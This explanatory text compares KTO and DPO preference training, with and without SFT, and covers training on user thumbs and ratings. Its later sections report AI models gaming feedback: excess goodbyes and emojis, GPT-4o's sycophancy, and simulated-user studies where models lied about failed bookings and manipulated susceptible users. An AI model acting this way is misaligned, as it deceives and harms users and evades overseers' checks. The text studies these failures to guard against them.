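Ethayarajh and colleagues first ran DPO and KTO on Pythia and Llama models from 2023, both after SFT and directly on the pretrained models.

KTO alone had a higher win rate than DPO alone on all three Llama models. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the gap was significant (p < 0.01) at 7 and 30 billion parameters. KTO alone also matched SFT followed by DPO. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, it was competitive with SFT followed by KTO. None of the other methods tested could skip SFT in this way.

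"Competitive" means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, each win rate had a 90% interval of about ±3.7 points, so a test like this could miss a benefit of a few points from SFT.

KTO and DPO did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. The researchers suggest that a model needs some minimum capacity before a difference appears. Capacity can't mean size alone, because the gap was clear on Llama-7B and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters. They also say the pretrained model must be "sufficiently good", which fits better, but they don't explain how to tell in advance whether a model is good enough.

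Skipping SFT in this experiment removed a training run but no data, because the SFT targets were a subset of the preferred responses, which KTO received as desirable examples anyway. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a team with very few good responses could skip SFT.

Doing SFT before DPO did not always prevent rambling. In one published sample, a user asks for shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. The Llama-30B model trained with SFT and then DPO answers, then invents four more questions from the user and replies to each, at which point the researchers cut the text off. The same base model trained with SFT and KTO names three shows and stops. We can't tell from one sample how common this was.

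Ethayarajh and colleagues also write that KTO works without a reference model or SFT, though less well. The variant without a reference model assumes that every response has the same probability under that model, which saves memory. On GSM8K it scored 47.5%, between DPO and standard KTO. But those runs started from a model that had been through SFT, so they support only the claim about the reference model.

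### Newer models and different settings

The revised KTO paper recommends settings for UltraFeedback, with results for newer models.

| Starting model | Extra SFT before KTO | Beta | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Yes | 0.05 | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| Llama-3 8B | No | 0.10 | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Yes | 0.10 | 13.01 | 32.39 | 61.11 |
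| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | No | 0.50 | 16.63 | 20.41 | 60.35 |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | No | 0.25 | 18.86 | 64.28 | 76.42 |

For Llama-3 8B, SFT made little difference. The largest gap, 2.3 points on GSM8K, is about 30 of 1,319 problems, a little more than one standard error. These results are the best evidence that the 2024 result extends beyond the first Llama models.

In the Qwen rows, "no SFT" means no further SFT, because the starting model is the Instruct version, which its developers had already fine-tuned. Skipping the extra stage gave a higher AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered BIG-Bench Hard by 12 points. Beta also changed, from 0.10 to 0.50, so the two rows don't isolate the effect of SFT. Beta may not be the main cause, since the same change on Mistral-7B lowered BIG-Bench Hard by only 0.8 points, from 52.6 to 51.8. Without the Qwen model's score before this training, it's also unclear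 whether SFT raised the BIG-Bench Hard score or KTO alone lowered it.

The different betas follow the researchers' recommendations of 0.1 in most cases, lower values when SFT has already used the same data, and values up to 0.5 when the reference model is very good. A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best for KTO with or without SFT.

In the last row, Llama-3 8B Instruct, which had gone through its developers' full post-training before KTO, scored 18.5 points higher on GSM8K than the base model trained with KTO alone. KTO may replace a short SFT stage, but one run on UltraFeedback doesn't replace a developer's full post-training. The table has no DPO runs, so it doesn't show whether DPO still needs SFT on these models.

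### An independent check on Mistral-7B

Saeidi and colleagues trained the raw Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with four losses and compared the resulting models with a version given only SFT on UltraChat. On MT-Bench, KTO and CPO came close to the SFT model, while DPO and IPO fell below it.

CPO, or contrastive preference optimization, is a 2024 method that learns from pairs. Its loss is

L_CPO = −log σ( β · log π(y_w|x) − β · log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x)

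The last term is the ordinary SFT loss on the winner, so CPO performs SFT and preference training together. IPO, like DPO, depends only on the gap between the two implied rewards, so both ignore a fall in probability shared by the two responses. DPO and IPO did badly without SFT, while the two losses that respond to a shared fall did well. This fits the explanation above, though the evidence comes from only four methods, one model and a small benchmark. It also suggests that skipping SFT doesn't require single labels, since CPO uses pairs.

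This result is weaker than the claim about Llama because it shows that KTO can match SFT, but not that SFT adds nothing before KTO.

On academic tests, skipping SFT usually helped. Each cell gives the score with SFT first, then the score without it.

| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
| DPO | 30.6, 36.0 | 44.8, 51.2 | 59.9, 63.1 |
| IPO | 31.3, 19.9 | 41.4, 52.3 | 59.9, 62.4 |
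| CPO | 27.9, 34.2 | 45.1, 50.0 | 59.1, 62.6 |
| KTO | 34.7, 42.2 | 45.9, 53.0 | 59.5, 62.3 |

Every score except IPO's on GSM8K rose when the researchers left out SFT, and DPO gained about as much as KTO. SFT on UltraChat may have weakened Mistral's arithmetic and general knowledge. If so, skipping it avoided that loss but taught the model nothing extra. The paper doesn't report the raw model's scores, which would show whether this happened.

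These tests would also miss most rambling. TruthfulQA and MMLU score a model's choice among fixed options, so it doesn't matter whether the model stops when it should. On GSM8K the model writes out its answer, but the prompt contains five worked examples that show the format. A team that judged DPO without SFT by these scores alone could release a model that writes the user's messages as well as its own.

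As in the runs after SFT, all four methods shared one beta and one learning rate. The learning rate was a tenth of what the KTO researchers recommend. KTO might have done better on MT-Bench with its own settings, as might DPO with a beta chosen for a model without SFT.

### Answers that grow after SFT

KTO kept answer length steady on Llama, but not in every experiment. In Guo and colleagues' Pythia-6.9B runs with beta at 0.1, KTO's answers roughly doubled in length and its win rate fell. DPO's answers also lengthened, and its win rate fell substantially.

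Pythia had already been through SFT, so this is not a test of skipping it. The result does weaken the idea that absolute scoring keeps length under control. The two results are compatible, since KTO also had no significant advantage over DPO on Pythia models in the 2024 tests.

The lengthening after SFT also looks different from a raw model's rambling. In two of its samples, the DPO model stays within its own turn but pads its answer. In one, a user remarks that a diplomat's job sounds interesting, and the model replies with a long paragraph that repeatedly says how rewarding the work is. In the other, a user asks for books on whether someone is right for marriage, and the model lists twelve titles, six of them versions of *The Five Love Languages*. Such a model has learned when to end its turn but has also learned to pad it, so more SFT on where to stop would probably not fix this.

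### What "without SFT" means for recent base models

The clearest results on skipping SFT come from Llama and Mistral-7B, both released in 2023. Recent base models are pretrained on data that includes many instructions with answers, and sometimes whole conversations. These models have in effect already had some SFT, so models described as "without SFT" can differ in how much they have had.

If the base model already answers a question and stops, DPO has less to learn about stopping, so its disadvantage without SFT should shrink. Some disadvantage should remain, because nothing in DPO's loss restores the habit if training erodes it. KTO's estimated reference point should also stay lower, since the model has less general chat style left to learn. These are predictions from the loss functions, and none of the experiments above tests them. The 2025 runs by Guo and colleagues all began after SFT.

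Before deciding whether to skip SFT, a developer can give the base model a few hundred prompts in the chat format that training will use and count how often it ends its turn after one answer. If it rarely does, DPO alone is a poor choice, and KTO or a loss with an SFT term is safer. If it usually does, the developer can try both DPO and KTO without SFT, but should repeat the count during training, because accuracy on multiple-choice tests won't show whether the model still stops after one answer.

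## Training on users' thumbs and annotators' ratings

KTO's main practical appeal is that products collect feedback all the time, but this feedback doesn't come as the good-or-bad labels KTO requires. Users click a thumb, choose a number of stars, keep an answer or rewrite it, and a developer has to decide which of these actions mean good, bad or nothing. A model trained on the result can also learn to please users in unintended ways, such as flattering them, saying goodbye early and, in simulations, lying.

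### What each kind of feedback can mean

| What the user does | Reasonable training label | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Good or bad | The click may not be about the answer |
| Clicks nothing | None | Most users never click |
| Gives stars or a score | Good above one cut-off, bad below another | People use the scale differently |
| Accepts the output | Good, with a low weight | The user may accept it only to fix it later |
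| Edits the output | A preference pair, with the edited version as the winner | The edit may add facts the prompt didn't contain |
| Asks for another answer | Bad, with a low weight | The user may only be curious |

Treating silence as disapproval is an easy mistake. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Meta labeled each response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, then trained a classifier to predict hearts. That is reasonable for a classifier, which can rank responses correctly even when most of the good ones have no heart. Given the same labels, KTO would treat the zeros as undesirable examples and lower the probability of about 999 in every thousand responses, although users had no complaint about most of them.

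A user's edit is one of the few actions in ordinary use that produce a preference pair, but the pair can be misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations in which a user was unhappy with an answer and the model tried again. A reward model scored the second answer higher 58% of the time when given the user's complaint, but only 25% of the time when given just the original request. The second answer often met a request that wasn't in the first prompt. Edits have the same problem when a user adds a private detail or changes their mind. Before training, a developer should therefore keep only the edits that correct errors, or add the missing instruction to the prompt.

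### A five-point scale with two cut-offs

Suppose annotators or users have rated 10,000 answers from 1 to 5. With one cut-off, ratings of 4 and 5 are good and the rest are bad, and the 1,500 answers rated 3 make up half of the bad labels. With two cut-offs, ratings of 4 and 5 are good, 1 and 2 are bad, and the developer leaves out the 3s. In the last column, extreme ratings count twice as much as moderate ones.

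| Rating | Answers | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | Good | 2 |
| 4 | 3,000 | Good | 1 |
| 3 | 1,500 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 600 | Bad | 1 |
| 1 | 900 | Bad | 2 |

The good answers now have a total weight of 11,000 and the bad ones 2,400. The developer should choose KTO's class weights from these totals, not from the counts. With λ_D at 1, the recommended range puts λ_U between about 3.1 and 4.6. At the top of that range, a one-star rating counts about nine times as much as a four-star rating. The developer should also read a sample of the one-star answers before training, because some of the ratings will be complaints about a slow app or an unwelcome fact.

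The evidence for weighting by strength comes from reward models. Wang and colleagues coded the strength of each preference as m = 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, then compared two ways of using m with the standard loss:

scaled loss = −m · log σ( r_w − r_l )

margin loss = −log σ( r_w − r_l − m )

Here r_w and r_l are the rewards of the winner and the loser. The scaled loss treats a "much better" pair as three copies of a "slightly better" one, while the margin loss requires a wider gap between the two rewards. The standard and margin losses both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. The weights in the table above work like the scaled loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest similar weighting for KTO, but the result for reward models supports it only indirectly.

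It's less clear how to use mid-scale scores. A 3 can mean that the answer was adequate, or that the rater was unsure or didn't care. When Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements and pairs without a clear preference, agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But removing disagreements always raises agreement, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels train a better model.

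A test at Meta suggests that the cleaning matters more for evaluation than for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators compared each pair of answers, and the researchers trained reward models on different selections of the judgements.

| Training data | Accuracy on test pairs with one random label | Accuracy on test pairs where all three agreed |
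|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Only pairs where all three agreed | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| Every pair, with one random label | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on one randomly chosen label per answer worked as well as training only on answers with unanimous labels, perhaps because the unanimous set was smaller. But the improvement over the untrained model barely showed up on the noisy test set. A developer can therefore tolerate some doubtful labels in training, but needs a test set of answers that several people judged the same way.

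### Adjusting for the rater and the prompt

Some people give almost everything five stars and others almost never do. One remedy is to subtract each rater's average, but this fails for generous raters. If Ana's average is 4.6, even her 5s are only 0.4 above it, so she would never give a good label if the cut-off were half a point above her average. It is safer to keep a label only when the rating is high and above the rater's average, or low and below it.

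| Rater | Usual average | This rating | Label from two cut-offs | Distance from average | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.6 | 5 | Good | +0.4 | Good |
| Ana | 4.6 | 4 | Good | −0.6 | None |
| Ana | 4.6 | 2 | Bad | −2.6 | Bad |
| Ben | 2.8 | 4 | Good | +1.2 | Good |
| Ben | 2.8 | 3 | None | +0.2 | None |
| Carla | 1.5 | 2 | Bad | +0.5 | None |

Many users rate only one answer, so their average is that rating and the distance is always zero. The usual fix is to pull each average toward the overall average, as if every user had also given a few typical ratings:

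baseline = ( sum of the user's ratings + k · overall average ) / ( number of ratings + k )

In the example, the overall average is 3.86. With k = 5, a user whose only rating is 1 star has a baseline of 3.4. That rating is 2.4 below the baseline, so it is still labeled bad.

Differences between prompts need a similar correction. Suppose 90% of the labels on travel questions are good, but only 40% of those on legal questions are, because users dislike cautious answers. KTO would push most legal answers down, including some of the best available. A developer can prevent this by balancing the good and bad labels within each topic. With 400 good and 600 bad labels on legal questions, a weight of 0.67 on the bad ones makes the two totals equal, so training no longer pushes down whatever all legal answers have in common. In a topic with 900 good and 100 bad labels, the bad ones need a weight of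 9, which also magnifies any errors among them. Balancing can't help with topics whose labels are all good or all bad.

These adjustments are based on arithmetic, and a search found no experiment that tested them with KTO. However, Nie and colleagues did observe the problem the adjustments address. The ratio of positive to negative feedback varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict the feedback by recognising the type of request, without judging the answer. A related problem arose when they picked difficult prompts by low average reward score. The scores reflected factors such as conversation length, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. They then picked the prompts whose answers varied most in score, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

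### Duplicates

A popular prompt or an enthusiastic user can supply thousands of nearly identical examples. Nie and colleagues grouped prompts by the similarity of their text and removed close matches. They also limited any one character to 3% of the conversations. A cap on labels per user would serve the same purpose.

Duplicates also distort the reference point, which KTO estimates from deliberately mismatched prompts and responses in each batch. If two neighbouring examples in a batch share a prompt, the mismatched response is actually an answer to that prompt. Suppose it is a good response with an implied reward of 20. In a batch of four, that pair raises the estimate by 5, and every example in the batch looks worse than it should. Shuffling the data usually separates duplicates, unless there are very many of them.

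When many people rate the same response, the developer can keep all the labels or merge them. If the raters disagree, keeping every label weakens KTO's push toward or away from the response, as also happens when judges disagree about a pair. Replacing the labels with the majority label gives a full push but hides the disagreement.

### Likes for images

In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) adapted KTO to Stable Diffusion v1-5, which generates images from text by removing noise in many small steps. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, applies the KTO loss to each step. They present it as a way to learn from likes and dislikes, but the labels they trained on came from comparisons. They used the Pick-a-Pic dataset, which records which of two images a person preferred for a prompt. They labelled an image desirable if it had won at least one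 comparison and undesirable otherwise, so an image that won once and lost four times counts as desirable.

This produced 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images. Li and colleagues then drew 80% of the training examples from the desirable set, so each desirable image was about 12 times as likely to appear as each undesirable one. The resulting four-to-one ratio of desirable to undesirable examples is far higher than Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for text.

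Human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to those of the original model 75% of the time, to those of a model fine-tuned only on preferred images 72% of the time, and to those of Diffusion-DPO, the equivalent of DPO for images, 69% of the time. The study collected 300 judgements in total. If they were split evenly among the three comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the lead over Diffusion-DPO is probably real. Diffusion-KTO's win rate over Diffusion-DPO ranged from 51.6% to 78.4% across automatic scorers. Li and colleagues used the released Diffusion-DPO model instead of training their own, so the two methods didn't have the same tuning.

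The result supports KTO's loss but provides little evidence about real likes. Pick-a-Pic contributors were shown two images and asked to choose, whereas people who like an image online decide for themselves to react to it.

### Why real thumbs differ from split pairs

Labels made by splitting preference pairs come from people or models who judged every pair they received. Users judge only when they choose to, and most don't. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 study of chatbots, users voted on individual messages too rarely to provide a good training signal, even though they had been told to vote. The bot trained on those votes received no more upvotes than the others. Han and colleagues report about one heart per 1,000 messages, so the 100,000 hearts in their training set correspond to about 100 million messages.

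The few users who click a thumb aren't a random sample. Suppose an answer satisfies 800 of 1,000 users. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others click, the log will contain 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, so an answer that most users liked will look bad. Class weights can correct the overall ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down, but they can't recover the opinions of people who never click. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on hearts learns mostly from those conversations.

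A thumb also may not be a judgement of the answer it is attached to. It may reflect the topic, the speed of the reply or whether the model agreed with the user. Nie and colleagues found several patterns of this kind in Meta's data:

- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model of thumbs favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
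- The mood of earlier turns predicted the thumb better than the quality of the last answer did.

Some developers infer feedback from what users write next instead of using rating buttons. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) considers whether the user replies, how long the reply is and how positive it sounds, and calls these coarse proxies for quality. For instance, a user may reply at length because they are angry.

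Estimates of how often users give written feedback vary widely. *WildReward* (2026) reports on 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. About 82% were neutral and 17% negative, which leaves roughly 1% positive. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in chat logs, but they counted rephrased questions and requests for clarification as negative feedback, and most of their 109 conversations came from a set already annotated for feedback. Automatic detection is also unreliable. On fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o-mini with Liu and colleagues' best prompt found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

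Even genuine praise can reward bad responses. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones, partly because users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. WildReward describes the reverse, where users complain after the model correctly refuses a sensitive question. However, refusals made up under 3% of responses in Liu and colleagues' logs and were about equally common before praise, before complaints and in random samples. Refusals therefore probably matter less for total noise than for safety.

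### What happened when developers trained on it

Han and colleagues ran the clearest public test of training on real users' reactions. They used the heart classifier as one of three rewards in reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The other two rewards, for helpfulness and safety, were learned from annotators' comparisons. They then tested three versions of the model on live users, with about a million prompts for each version.

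| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 9.7% gain is about 97 extra hearts per million messages, and its 95% interval runs from under 1% to 19%. The 28% gain is much more certain. The models' tone became more cheerful. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

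The model got some of its hearts by saying "bye" more often. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user hadn't finished. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues found that their classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the other rewards had to keep the model's answers accurate.

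The hearts were more useful as a measurement. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the classifier's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts each version later got from users. Developers can use such a score, without training on it, to spot a version that users will dislike.

Nie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after 15 versions of their character models. They relied on trained annotators' comparisons for their main reward. They also experimented with models that predicted thumbs and other user signals, but decided these weren't suitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used the predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing the conversation only to help choose good answers for SFT. Seven of their eight versions after the public launch increased engagement, which measures how much people used the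 product, not whether the answers were good for them.

The exception was version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Use fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters. The model had learned to score well on one reward model without becoming better, and its use of emojis rose sharply.

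Liu and colleagues found that rewarding answers that users praised and suppressing those they criticised could make a model worse. They therefore had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers in chat logs, using what the users had said, and trained on the rewritten answers. This helped on the short questions of MT-Bench, but not on the longer, more complex ones of WildBench.

A search found no published comparison of KTO and DPO on thumbs collected from real users. Meta's studies used classifiers and reinforcement learning, so they show how good the signal is but not whether KTO or DPO handles it better.

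### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving thumbs data happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

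OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't estimate how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

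Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks. Its other evaluations and a trial with a small group of users went well. The company released the model based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

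### Simulated users and the 2% result

Experiments with simulated users can test training that a company wouldn't risk on real people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models. After each round, they used KTO to train the model on the conversations that users had rated especially well or especially badly, then repeated the process with the new model.

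They built four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. In another, a travel assistant's booking tool failed, but users could see only what the assistant told them. The other two covered advice on risky choices and political opinions. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

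In these runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting, so Williams and colleagues reran that setting with a mixture of users. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the model still learned to give them harmful answers, while behaving properly with the other 98%.

Feedback from susceptible users, 2% of the total, rarely competes with the other 98%, because a language model's answer depends on the whole prompt, and here the prompt contained hints about the user's character. All the feedback on answers to susceptible users favoured the harmful answers, and everyone else's feedback applied to different prompts. If the model can tell the two groups apart, the majority's labels don't correct what it learns from the minority. The effect persisted when the prompts didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

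Two remedies helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in publicly available safety data, split into good and bad examples, did little to make the therapy chatbot safer, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking at all. Training often left scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests unchanged, including those of the 2% model.

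The study's main weakness is that its users were language models told what to reward, and real people may be more or less susceptible. The researchers argue that only a small minority needs to behave like the simulated users, which is a modest assumption for a product with millions of users.

### Would comparisons have avoided these harms?

Preference pairs would help with some of the problems, because both answers respond to the same conversation. They also remove the difference between generous and strict raters. They would probably have weakened the bias toward last messages, since both answers would come at the same point in the conversation, although raters could still prefer a warm goodbye to a clarifying question.

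Preference pairs wouldn't help when the user prefers the harmful answer. A person who wants agreement will choose the more flattering reply. If one reply says that a booking succeeded and the other admits that it failed, a user who can't see the booking system will probably prefer the first. OpenAI's trials with users track choices between side-by-side answers as well as thumbs, and they gave no clear warning about the sycophantic update. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to emerge with any training method, because they attribute it to imperfect feedback. In their early experiments, a different method that also used no pairs gave similar results, but their main experiments didn't test pairwise data.

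Comparisons don't prevent a model from exploiting a reward either. Nie and colleagues trained their preference models on annotators' comparisons, and version 12 still overfitted, although its reward may also have included predicted user signals.

Who gives the feedback matters more here than whether it comes as single labels or preference pairs. Williams and colleagues point out that users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, while a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will score its answer and so can't tailor its manipulation to that person. An annotator can also see a log of what the model did. Collecting single labels from informed annotators could therefore prevent harms that users' comparisons would not.

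### Checks before and during training

Before training, a developer should test whether the labels depend on the answers. One way is to train one small classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone and another to predict it from the prompt and answer together. If the first is right 78% of the time and the second 80%, the thumbs mostly reflect what people asked. The same comparison can show whether the labels mostly reflect length, emojis or common phrases. Han and colleagues could have predicted the goodbyes from the training data, where "bye" doubled the chance of a heart.

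It also helps to have annotators judge a few hundred random answers that users didn't rate. If they consider 80% of these good but only 30% of the thumbs are up, the thumbs come from unusual users or unusual conversations. Annotators should separately check a sample of thumbs-up on refusals, medical or legal advice, and actions that the user couldn't observe. The developer should remove any labels that reward a false claim.

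During training, the most useful safeguard is a judge that was not trained on user feedback. Nie and colleagues now aim for each new version to beat the previous one in about 60% of comparisons scored by their reward models. They treat anything above 65% as a warning, especially if the reward models trained on internal and user data disagree. KTO doesn't use a reward model, but a developer can train one on thumbs and another on annotators' judgements, and use both to compare each checkpoint with the starting model. If the thumbs model's preference for the new answers keeps rising while the other model's falls, training should stop.

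Simple counts of response length, follow-up questions, emojis, flattery and goodbyes can reveal problems that a judge misses. When one of these counts rises, the cause may be in the prompts. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that their reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

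Because of the 2% result, developers need a more specific test. They can write several versions of each sensitive prompt that differ only in what they reveal about the user, who might seem confident in one and lonely or dependent in another. The advice should not become less honest or less safe as the user becomes easier to influence. Averages over ordinary traffic won't show whether it does, since a random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with susceptible users. OpenAI has said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.
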